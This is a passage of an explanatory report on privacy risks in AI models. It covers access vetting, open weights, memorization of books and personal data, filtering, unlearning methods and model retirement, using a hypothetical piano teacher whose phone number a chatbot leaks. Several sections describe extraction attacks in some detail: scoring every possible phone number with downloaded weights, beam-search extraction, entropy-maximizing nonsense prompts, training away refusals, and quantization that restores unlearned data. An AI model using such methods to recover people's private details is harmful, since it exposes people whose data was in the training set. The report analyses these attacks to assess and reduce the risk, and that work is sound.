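A large drug company can meet OpenAI's conditions more easily than a laboratory with three employees. The laboratory may have nobody to put in charge of insider threats, and its employees may have no one to report misconduct to except the person who committed it. Location has also been a barrier, as GPT-Rosalind was limited to the United States for almost five months. In August 2026, while enrolling the first participants in its life sciences program, Anthropic told other researchers in biology and chemistry that they were still limited to its weaker Opus models.

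OpenAI has since widened access somewhat. Laboratories at US universities can apply for GPT-Rosalind through an academic plan that includes free seats but not the API. OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers of biodefence tools, such as systems that detect outbreaks early.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that established institutions sponsor independent researchers. The institution would vet the researcher, apply on their behalf and answer for any misuse. But it would risk its own access for someone it may hardly know, so many institutions would probably decline. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, which seems unfair to a capable scientist who has no contacts. They leave the appeals process to each company.

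### When an approved account is misused

A criminal can avoid vetting by stealing the account of someone who has passed it. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved credentials stolen or misappropriated from business customers, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Monitoring may work fairly well here, because a thief is likely to use the account differently from its owner.

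An insider is harder to catch because a scientist with a real job and a suitable research purpose can ask slightly more dangerous questions each month without straying far from her application. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access system fully solves this problem, and that a government with enough resources could set up a front institution. They argue that vetting is still worthwhile because it deters people acting alone and lets investigators trace misuse to a named person and employer. Suspending the account stops further questions, but the user keeps any answers already saved.

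Feldman and colleagues also want companies to share lists of the people and institutions they have banned, so that someone who loses access to one model can't move to another. A scientist listed by mistake would lose access to other companies' models too. Such a list could also harm people who merely share a name with someone on it, as a terror watch list harmed the historian David Mayer.

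## Open weights

A developer that releases *open weights* lets anyone download a model's parameters, run the model on their own computer and modify it. Meta has done this with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and Google with Gemma. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The filters, rate limits and identity checks on a hosted model run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download.

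### What an attacker gains from a copy

An API customer may need thousands of samples to estimate how likely a model is to produce a certain text, while someone with the weights can calculate the exact probability in one pass. For example, to test whether a model links a woman's name to the phone number 555-6789, an attacker with the weights can give the model a sentence containing both and multiply the probabilities of the number's tokens. An API customer with log probabilities could do the same calculation, but would see the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens at each position.

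With open weights, an attacker who knows only a person's area code can score all ten million possible phone numbers. A dishonest auditor could try the same with a scoring service, but would face a cap on queries. At 1,000 numbers a second, the search would take less than three hours. The highest-scoring number may be wrong, because some digit patterns are more likely than others regardless of the name. A careful attacker would repeat the search with invented names and look for a number that scores well only with the real name.

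The attacker also chooses the decoding method, and can use beam search. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) used it to find near copies as well as exact ones. After one prompt from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing with the exact text. Two slightly different versions had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of getting one of the three was 35.8%. Estimating such a chance reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage, while the beam search takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. When the researchers included near copies, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. A near copy of a private letter still reveals what the letter says, but a phone number with one wrong digit is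 useless.

An attacker can run an open-we

ights model on his own machine, where nobody limits the number of attempts or sees the prompts. He can also inspect the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. Nobody has shown how to read a phone number directly from them. A more practical use of the internals is to calculate how each change to a prompt would affect the model's predictions, and use that to design a better prompt.

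Refusals are a weak obstacle. The owner of a copy can train them away, as a fine-tuning customer can, but nobody screens the owner's training examples. The owner can also leave out the special markers that format text as a conversation, which makes the model more likely to continue a text than to answer. Many developers also publish the base model, which has had no chat training.

### What the developer gives up

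The developer of an open-weight model such as GPT-2 can't recall copies that people have downloaded or make their owners install a fix. The developer also has no logs that would show whether someone has already extracted a person's phone number from the model.

A licence can forbid this kind of use, but the developer may never learn of a breach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

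Nobody knows exactly how many people use open-weight models in late 2026, because a downloaded model doesn't have to send anything back to its developer. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Meta announced in March 2025 that total downloads of its Llama models had passed one billion. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since one person may download a model many times and one copy may serve a whole company.

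### Two hundred books in fourteen models

The most detailed measurements of memorization in open-weight models concern books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used texts from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The first version of the paper covered 13 models, and the expanded version covers 14 models and 200 books. The researchers picked half of the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

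The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that the model, prompted with the first 50 tokens, would continue with the other 50. For *The Great Gatsby* this meant about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. A passage's probability can be low even when each token is likely, since a model that gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance produces all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

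The researchers then calculated the share of each book that lay within at least one extractable passage. The table shows this share for two novels at three stricter thresholds. All three models had been trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
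| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter* and *1984* and about 49% of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorized about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. In a random sample from Books3, only about 0.6% of passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. An average like this is a poor guide to how much a model has memorized of a particular book, and presumably no better a guide to what it has memorized about a particular person.

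The amount of text that could be extracted also depended on the length of the prompt. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% was extractable with 800-token prompts.

To check for false alarms, the researchers tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they found nothing extractable except the copyright notice and popular quotations. No other passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. The results on the older books are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

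These tests required the researchers to supply half of each passage, so they don't show that someone without the book could obtain it. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first *Harry Potter* book. The model generated 50 tokens at a time by beam search, with up to 3,000 tokens of its own earlier output as context. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers' program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly complete copy of the 304-page book. On a scale where 1 is identical, its similarity to the original was 0.992, and most of the differences were in formatting.

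Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case. They also note that a low probability does not always offer much protection against someone with the weights. Beam search can often retrieve, in one attempt, a near copy of a passage that random sampling would reproduce exactly only once in a thousand attempts.

### Prompts designed to confuse a model

An attacker who doesn't know what a model trained on can't supply the opening of a memorized passage. *Retracing the Past*, published in November 2025, adds a fine-tuning attack to a method that needs no such knowledge. The researchers first gave 500 prompts to Llama 2 70B, each asking it to repeat a token. In 78% of cases, it eventually stopped repeating. When it then produced training text, a run of very uncertain predictions came just before.

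They measured the uncertainty with entropy, which for each position is

H = −Σ p(token) · log p(token),

summed over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when the probability is spread over many. The attack searches for a short string of tokens with the highest possible average entropy. In each of up to 200 rounds, it uses the model's internal calculations to pick promising replacements, tries 256 altered strings and keeps the best. The final string is usually nonsense to a human reader. The attacker then lets the model continue from it.

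The study reports a 22.2% success rate on Llama 2 70B, meaning that 111 of 500 outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also appear in public collections of training data. The rate does not measure how much of the training data the attack recovered or how much of the generated text was copied. Meta has not published the training data for Llama 2, so the researchers could only check for text that Meta had probably used.

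Random strings of tokens, which an attacker could also send to an API, succeeded 10.8% of the time. Access to the weights therefore roughly doubled the success rate. Asking the model to repeat a word succeeded once in 500 attempts. Combined with fine-tuning, the attack produced exact matches in 2.8% to 6.0% of outputs from three chat models. The study's introduction gives 18.8% for one of these models, but that figure includes outputs with up to ten wrong tokens.

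The attacker can't choose what the model outputs. The matches included a passage beginning "The Lord is my shepherd" and descriptions of software, and the study did not count personal details separately.

### Personal data in recent models

Few studies have measured how much personal data recent open-weight models reveal. Subramani and colleagues point out that most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers can't easily tell whether a model memorized an address or produced it by chance. The OLMo models are an exception, but their developers filtered personal information from the data before training.

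The largest test of recent models is by Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They collected 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from English web pages in the Pile and gave each model the 200 tokens before each one. They then repeated the test with the prompts translated into other languages. These are the numbers of correct answers for three of their seven models:

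| Model | Emails, English prompt | Emails, French prompt | Phone numbers, English prompt | Phone numbers, French prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |
| GPT-J 6B | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |

GPT-J was trained on the Pile, but Meta and Alibaba have not said whether the other two models were. Llama 3.2 3B gave 7% of the email addresses and 13% of the phone numbers correctly. The phone number rate is far higher than the roughly 3% that Subramani and colleagues got from Pythia with shorter prompts.

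Some of the answers may have come from the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained. The score is the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the answer, divided by the length of the answer. For example, if a web page gives a fax number that differs from the phone number only in the last of seven digits, the score is 6/7, or 0.86.

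The largest of these models gave only 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers correctly. The phone numbers it got right had an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.18 for the others. When Luo and colleagues excluded the prompts with high scores, almost no correct answers remained. They conclude that earlier studies exaggerated how much personal data models memorize. However, excluding these prompts also removes any detail that a model did memorize if the prompt contained a similar string.

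The French results suggest that this can't explain most of the phone numbers in the table. A translation normally leaves a fax number unchanged, so a model that was adapting the fax number should have done nearly as well in French. GPT-J wrote a phone number in response to 1,547 of the French prompts, but only 18 were correct. It probably needed the original English wording to recall the others. Nazare and colleagues see the answers that were still correct after translation as memories that a model can retrieve from prompts in several languages, but for some of them it is just as plausible that the model adapted a similar number in the prompt.

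The internal activations give some support to the view of Nazare and colleagues. In the Llama and Qwen models, translating an email prompt closely into French, Italian or Spanish changed the activations less than paraphrasing it in English did. Paraphrasing the English prompts also reduced the number of correct email addresses to between a quarter and a third of the original number. An attacker who knows roughly a page's content but not its wording would therefore get far fewer correct addresses.

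Contact details are only part of what a model may hold about a person. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested facts such as occupation and place of birth for 200 people listed in Wikidata, a public database. For each fact, the test compared the true answer with 100 false ones. With the settings Staufer used, the score for each possible answer v works out as

score(v) = average NLL(v with similar names) − NLL(v with the real name),

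where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is lower for a more probable sentence. The similar names are scrambled versions of the real one, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". A high score means that the answer fits the real person better than people with similar names, which helps to separate knowledge about the person from a guess based on how the name looks.

A fact counted as memorized only if the true answer ranked first for all eleven phrasings of the fact. By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. When one successful phrasing was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. Even the lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, so the results may not apply to someone with almost no presence online.

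In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including actors, judges and technology executives. It always gave a precise birthday, but the birthdays of famous people are widely published. It gave a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time. A consistent answer can be wrong, and the researchers don't say how many of the addresses were real. None of these studies shows how often a recent model reveals the correct home address of an ordinary person.

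### The LLaMA leak

A developer may try to get the benefits of open weights with less risk by letting only approved people download them. Meta did this with the first LLaMA models, which it announced on February 24, 2023. Researchers had to apply, and Meta granted access case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to the files, but copies continued to circulate.

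The chance of a leak grows with the number of approved users. If 1,000 users each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A single leak puts copies outside the provider's control, and suspending the leaker's account does not retrieve them.

The largest model in the leak was LLaMA 65B, listed as "Llama 1 65B" in the table of books above. Nobody had published the confusion attack in 2023, but it later produced training text in 16% of this model's outputs. Anyone who kept the leaked file can now use the attack on it.

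Stealing a closed model's weights would have the same effect, although at first only the thief would have a copy. The developer could still improve the filters for its own customers, but those changes would not affect the stolen copy. Someone who stole Claude Fable's weights, for example, would have the model without its classifiers.

### The privacy case for open weights

Open weights also help people who want to find leaks and report them. Researchers could measure the memorized books in such detail because open weights let them calculate exact probabilities and choose the decoding method. Other researchers who doubt the results on phone numbers can download the same models and run a better test. The developer of a hosted model can change it or withdraw the access that a test requires.

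Outsiders can also partly check developers' own claims. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorized. Google's automated detector tends to flag too much, which makes the result somewhat more reassuring, but the result covers only the prompts Google tried. Anyone can download Gemma 3 and try others, though without the training data they may not be able to tell whether an address the model produces was memorized.

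The main advantage of open weights for users is that their prompts can stay on their own machines. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) tested how well models can infer people's ethnicity, partly from their names. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate in most of the tests, but researchers who use it must send the records to Google's servers, while those who use an open model can keep the records on their own computers. A hospital that can't let an AI company store its patients' records for 30 days could also run an open model itself. It would lose this advantage if it rented the model from a cloud service, because the service would receive the prompts.

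The hospital can also test a model before using it and keep that exact version, while a hosted model may change after the test. But the hospital has to provide its own filters and security. It should also retest the model after any fine-tuning, because Özcan and colleagues warn that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone noticing.

These benefits go mainly to a model's users, while the risk of extraction falls on people whose details were in the training data, many of whom will never use the model. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce the risks enough. For personal data, such evidence could come from independent researchers who test the model for memorized contact details before release.

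## Deletion and suppression after release

Suppose a piano teacher named Clara Wren finds that a chatbot gives strangers her mobile number, 555-0142, and asks the developer to make it stop. She once belonged to a choir with a public mailing list, and about 40 of her messages to it ended with the number. The training data included the list's archive, and the model memorized the number.

The developer can block the number in the model's answers, train a new model without it, try to make the existing model unlearn it, or retire the model. The times in this table are rough estimates.

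| Remedy | When it could take effect | What remains in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the number | Within days of a decision | The number, unchanged |
| Retraining without it | With the next model, probably months later | No memorized copy, if the developer found every message |
| Unlearning | Within weeks, including tests | Possibly a trace that someone could recover |
| Retiring the model | Usually after months of notice | The number, in a model that customers can no longer use |

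All four work on a model the developer hosts, whether for the general public or only for vetted users, but none changes a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

### Where the number comes from

Many chatbots also search the web, so an answer may contain a phone number that isn't in the weights. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, describes asking several chatbots for his own number. ChatGPT gave one that he had used for many years, along with an old address. It had apparently found both in a PDF of a public records request he made in 2016, so unlearning would not have prevented the disclosure.

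Wren can turn off web search, if the product allows it, and ask again. If the right seven digits still appear, the model has almost certainly memorized them, because a lucky guess is very unlikely.

The number may be stored in several places. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that search indexes, caches and a chatbot's saved memories can hold the same information as the weights, or bring it back after a developer has changed the weights. Evidence that the model has lost the number is therefore not enough to show that it is gone from the whole product.

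### Blocking the number

A filter is the fastest remedy. OpenAI lifted its block on the name David Mayer within days of deciding it was a mistake, and adding Wren's number to the filter's list should take no longer.

A filter should look for the phone number itself, because people may receive it without asking about its owner. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports on a Spanish man who got at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months. Gemini and ChatGPT had given his number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. A filter that looked only for his name would have missed these answers.

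To protect Wren in both directions, the filter would also have to check prompts. Gemini refused to give Novak his phone number, but when he typed in a number that he gives out freely, it correctly named him as the owner. The number was in the prompt, so a filter that checked only answers would have missed it.

If the developer sells API access, it must apply the filter to the API too. OpenAI's block on names affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the API. Vetted users may have a version with some filters removed, but the developer can keep this one on for them, because a biologist, for example, doesn't need Wren's number any more than other users do.

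The developer has to keep the number to block it. Bogen and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two privacy goals, since a company may have to retain the information it is trying to keep out of its answers. Wren's request would create a new record that links her name to her number and shows she wants the number kept private.

The developer could reduce the risk by storing a hash, a code computed from the number that can't be directly reversed. The filter would hash each phone number in an answer and compare the results with its list. But there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a thief who could compute a billion hashes a second would find hers within ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this unless the thief also steals the key.

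The list also needs updating. If Wren gives up her number and the phone company assigns it to a pharmacy, the filter will block a number that the pharmacy's customers need.

### What four companies offer

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how someone can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses. Wren could make this request without an account, but she would have to supply her phone number, links to chats that contain it, detailed reasons for removing it and proof of identity, such as a copy of her passport or driving licence.

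OpenAI decides each case separately, weighing privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Among other things, it considers whether the person has a public or professional role and how sensitive the information is. Wren has a strong case if she gives the number only to friends, and a weaker one if she advertises piano lessons with it. OpenAI promises only to keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses, not to change the weights or the training data. It gives no deadline for a decision.

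Anthropic asks people making a request to send their name and email address, and details such as a screenshot of the response, the prompt and any relevant web addresses. It considers each request under local law and may decline. It says its ability to find one person's data in its training material is limited because it does not link personal data there to particular people. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* describes people's rights over the training data as limited and the process as complex. In an archived privacy policy, Anthropic offered to make a reasonable effort to correct false personal data in Claude's outputs, but warned that this might not always be possible.

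According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), people covered by certain privacy laws can object to the processing of their data or ask Google to correct inaccurate data in Gemini's responses. They can do either through the Help Centre or the "Report legal issue" option below a response. Wren's number is accurate, so she would have to object rather than ask for a correction.

Meta mainly offers a right to object to future training, and stresses that an objection is not a request to delete personal information. A 2025 copy of its form for account holders says that Meta will stop using their public posts to develop future models, but may still use information about them from other sources, such as someone else's post. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), from Hamburg's data protection authority, pointed people without an account to a separate form that requires more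 details and supporting documents. Redact, which sells data deletion software, reports that Meta's form for data from outside sources now lets people report only a concern that personal information has appeared in a Meta model's response, and they can't use it to request deletion.

An objection to future training does not stop a copy of Llama on a stranger's computer from giving out Wren's number.

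### Training again without her messages

Retraining without the number is the most reliable way to remove it from the weights, and researchers often call this method the gold standard of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks because retraining removes only the data that the developer identifies.

Searching the training data for "555-0142" would find most of Wren's messages. It would miss copies of the number written as "555 0142", and a scanned concert programme in which a computer misread one digit. The developer must also decide how much to delete. Blanking out the number would be enough to stop the model memorizing it, but Wren may want her name removed as well, including from other singers' messages. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with photographs, where it is unclear whether a request to delete pictures of one person should cover family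 photos or pictures in which she only appears in the background.

No company will retrain a large model to remove one phone number. It could collect deletion requests and act on all of them before training its next model, but Wren would have to wait for that model, and the old one would still contain the number in the meantime. If customers have fine-tuned the old model, their versions also contain the number and will keep it after the new model is released.

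Some methods reduce the cost by organising the training differently from the start. For example, a developer could divide the data into 20 parts and train a separate component on each. To remove Wren's messages, it would retrain only the components that had used them. This gives the same guarantee as full retraining, but Bogen and colleagues note that a developer can't apply such a method to a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Llama 3 405B. Even the cheaper procedures are very expensive for models of that size.

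### Why removal and suppression are different goals

If Wren wants the calls to stop, suppression could be enough. She may instead object to the company having used her messages at all, and removal could address that. Bogen and colleagues argue that people often treat suppression and removal as interchangeable, and that neither guarantees the outputs they expect.

Suppressing Wren's data with a filter does not remove it from the model. If a law required the developer to remove the data, adding a filter would not satisfy the law, even if nobody ever saw her number again.

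Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. This excluded unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but some of the licensed images were personal photographs that showed the character. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model produced a recognisable version.

This objection is much stronger for a cartoon character than for a phone number. Mickey Mouse has a consistent appearance that a model can learn from many sources. If the developer finds every copy of Wren's number, the new model is very unlikely to guess it. Removal would work less well for information that a model can infer, such as her health.

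A model that has lost some information can still use it if a user supplies it in a prompt or a search engine finds it. Controlling a model's outputs also does not control what people do with them. For example, a chatbot might properly give out the phone number of Wren's music school, and a caller might use it to harass her.

Removing or suppressing one fact can change a model's answers to seemingly unrelated questions in ways that are hard to predict. For example, deleting a phone number might make the model worse at answering questions about choirs.

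Bogen and colleagues think courts and regulators should judge unlearning as a best effort with known limits. *SoK* suggests that suppression may be enough when the goal is to keep harmful knowledge out of answers, but that data protection law may require removal.

### Three ways to unlearn a number

Unlearning starts with the trained model and a *forget set*, the text whose influence the developer wants to remove. Here, the forget set is Wren's 40 messages. Most methods also use a *retain set* of other text, on which the model should perform as well as before.

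*SoK* defines the ideal result as a model that gives the same probabilities as one retrained without the forget set. A retrained model would treat Wren's number, 555-0142, like any other number, rather than give it a probability of zero.

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training. Training normally raises the probability of each passage in the data. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forget set by minimizing

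L_GA = average of log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the text x. In Wren's case, x might be "Clara Wren, mobile:" and y the number.

The logarithm has no lower limit. However improbable the number becomes, the method can reduce the loss further by making it more improbable still, and it may damage the rest of the model in the process. Developers therefore usually add a second term:

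L = L_GA + λ · L_retain.

L_retain can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a penalty for predictions that differ from the original model's. The constant λ sets the weight of this term. The developer should also apply gradient ascent only to the digits. Applying it to the complete messages would also make the model less likely to write "see you on Tuesday".

*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, reduces the damage by weakening the push as the model forgets. It minimizes

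L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β · log r),

where r is the current probability of the text divided by its probability in the original model, β is a positive constant, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Differentiating the formula shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with the strength multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent push equally hard. With β = 1, NPO's push falls to 18% of its initial strength once the number is a tenth as likely as at the start, and to 0.2% once it is a thousandth as likely. A smaller β makes the push fade more slowly. *SoK* cites a proof that the model drifts from the original exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent.

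The third approach changes the model's internal activations. The best-known version, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), picks one of the model's layers and a random direction u. It then minimizes

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖².

Here h is the activation of the model being changed, and h₀ is that of the original model. The constant c sets the length of the random vector, and α sets the importance of the retain set. The first term replaces the activations for Wren's messages with noise, so later layers no longer receive the cue that led to her number. The second term keeps the activations for other text close to the original ones.

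RMU doesn't require the later layers to lose anything they learned, so *SoK* classes it as suppression. It classes gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal because both are meant to reverse the effect of training, but it adds that recent research suggests many such methods only suppress what the model learned. Asking the model for the number can't show whether it was removed or only suppressed.

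### What happens when someone compresses the model

One way to look for suppressed information is to compress the model's weights through quantization, which rounds them to fewer possible values. Developers usually store each weight with 16 bits. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. A quantized model needs less memory and often runs faster.

Suppose those 16 values are evenly spaced from −0.30 to 0.30, which puts them 0.04 apart. Unlearning moves a weight from 0.213 to 0.209. Both round to 0.22, so the change disappears. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.0024 apart, and the old and new weights round to different values. In general, a change of 0.004 crosses a rounding boundary about one time in ten with 4 bits, and always with 8.

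If rounding during compression cancels most of the changes made by unlearning, the compressed model will behave more like a compressed copy of the original. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that some of the suppressed knowledge can then return. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls compression one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it requires no retraining or clever prompt.

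*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on Llama 2 7B using MUSE, a benchmark for making models forget news articles or books. The 8-bit models generally behaved much like the uncompressed ones, but the 4-bit models differed far more. Methods that protect a model's other abilities change the weights only slightly, and 4-bit rounding often erased those changes.

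Plain gradient ascent was an exception. Its forgetting seemed nearly complete even after 4-bit compression, but only because the method had badly damaged the model, and a model that can hardly answer anything will also fail to give out Wren's number. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) likewise found that gradient ascent and NPO ruined the compressed model's performance when used without a retain term.

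Newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning* introduces one called MASC and reports scores for how much text the model reproduces from the forget set and how well it answers questions about it. Lower scores mean more forgetting. These are its results before and after compression:

| Test | Before compression | With 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| News, reproducing text | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| News, answering questions | 19.37 | 28.80 |
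| Books, reproducing text | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Books, answering questions | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The researchers conclude that MASC still suppresses the text after compression. That conclusion is fair for the books, but the score on questions about the news rose by almost half. The scores alone don't show how much of the articles the model retains, because even a model that had never trained on them could answer some of the questions.

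*Loss Landscapes* describes a method that looks for weights at which forgetting survives small shifts, such as those caused by rounding when a model is compressed. It does this by disturbing about 0.1% of the parameters during unlearning. On the news test, the method improved the gap between what the model retained and what it forgot by up to 8.0% compared with SURE, an earlier method. In several settings, the compressed model scored better on the unlearning measures than the uncompressed one.

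*KUDA* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that alters a model's internal representations, and tests it with 8-bit and 4-bit compression. On MUSE, individual scores fluctuated at 4 bits, but the forgotten knowledge did not consistently return. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the compressed models scored about the same as the uncompressed ones, so compression had not brought that knowledge back. The 4-bit models lost some of their general ability.

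These studies cover articles, books and general knowledge, not phone numbers, so Wren's developer would have to compress its own model and test it for her number.

### What happens after further training

Further training can also bring information back, but a careless test will exaggerate the problem. If a researcher trains the unlearned model on Wren's number, the model will learn the number again, just as a model that had never seen it would.

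*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, describes a fairer design, in which researchers give the same small amount of training to the unlearned model and to a reference model trained only on the retain set. If the unlearned model consistently recovers the information faster, it probably still held some of it. For the choir, a researcher could unlearn the numbers of 100 members, train both models briefly on 20 of them, and ask for the other 80. If the unlearned model gave 30 of these correctly and the reference model gave none, the only plausible explanation would be that the unlearned model had retained them, since one singer's number doesn't help predict another's.

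The same study proposes a similar control for compression. It compares answers to questions about the forgotten material with answers to matched questions about other material, and counts an improvement as recovery only if the answers about other material did not improve by a similar amount. It also checks the activations for traces of the forgotten information, which can reveal knowledge the model no longer expresses.

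The ReGap experiments gave a more encouraging result for NPO. Fine-tuning a small model on its own guesses recovered almost none of the addresses that NPO had suppressed. But resisting one attack is weak evidence that a method will resist others. Xu and colleagues would consider a claim of removal unproven unless the developer set its pass marks in advance, tested every relevant part of the system under each kind of access, and tested again after later updates. For a hosted chatbot, that might mean checking whether it reveals Wren's number with search turned on and off, through the API, and after the next round of training.

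### Why public weights demand more

An unlearned model may be adequate behind an API. The developer decides whether to compress it and can test each compressed version before customers use it. The developer can also leave the filter in place. If someone finds a prompt that still produces Wren's number, the developer can run the unlearning again and update the model for everyone. Customers with fine-tuning access are a greater risk, but the developer can screen their training examples and check the model's answers. The same applies to vetted users, as long as they use the model on the developer's servers.

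If the developer publishes the unlearned weights, it loses these controls. Anyone can then compress the model, often just to run it on much cheaper hardware. At 4 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35. A hobbyist who compresses the model may restore Wren's number without knowing that she exists.

An attacker with the weights can also exploit unlearning that goes too far. Gradient ascent may make her number far less likely than a random one, so an attacker who scored all ten million possible numbers after her name could look for the least likely one. A filter can't hide this, because the attacker reads the probabilities directly.

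The situation is worse if the developer had already published the original model, because a corrected version does not replace the copies people have. Anyone with both versions could ask them about a list of people and see whose details had disappeared, which would suggest who had asked for deletion. This could work even if retraining had removed those details completely from the new version.

### Switching the model off

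OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates for the company's older models. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. On June 11, 2026, it told customers that it would shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11. The shutdown date for the last of the general GPT-3.5 Turbo models was October 23. Researchers extracted thousands of memorized passages from a model in that family in 2023, and because of the shutdown, nobody can now repeat the attack on it through the ordinary API.

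OpenAI can act faster if safety or the law requires it. A company seems very unlikely to withdraw a popular model from all its customers because of one phone number, though it might after thousands of justified complaints. A model for vetted users would be easier to withdraw at short notice because fewer people depend on it.

Retiring a model suppresses information without removing it. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point at which a model is no longer accessible, and does not promise to destroy the weights. Some developers who use a model may be able to keep using it after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. If the model's maker trained the replacement on the same choir archive, the replacement may also output Wren's number. She would have to check the new model and perhaps make another request.

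Developers cannot enforce a shutdown date on downloaded models. If a downloaded copy outputs Wren's number, she may never find out who is running it. Her only dependable remedy is to change the number and tell all her pupils.

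## Keeping personal and hazardous material out of training

If the developer had left every copy of Wren's number out of the training data, the model could not have memorized it. This would protect her at every access tier, because neither vetted users nor people who download the weights could extract a number the model never learned. But the developer must act before training, when it doesn't yet know who will object or which details will cause harm.

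### Leaving out sources and copies

In August 2025 OpenAI said that before training it excludes certain sources (including sites that mainly collect personal data), removes duplicate content, and masks personal details in the remaining text.

Excluding a source is easy, because the developer needs only a list of websites. This works well for a site that sells home addresses, but it does little to protect someone like Wren, whose number was in the archive of a choir's mailing list, which nobody would class as a personal data site.

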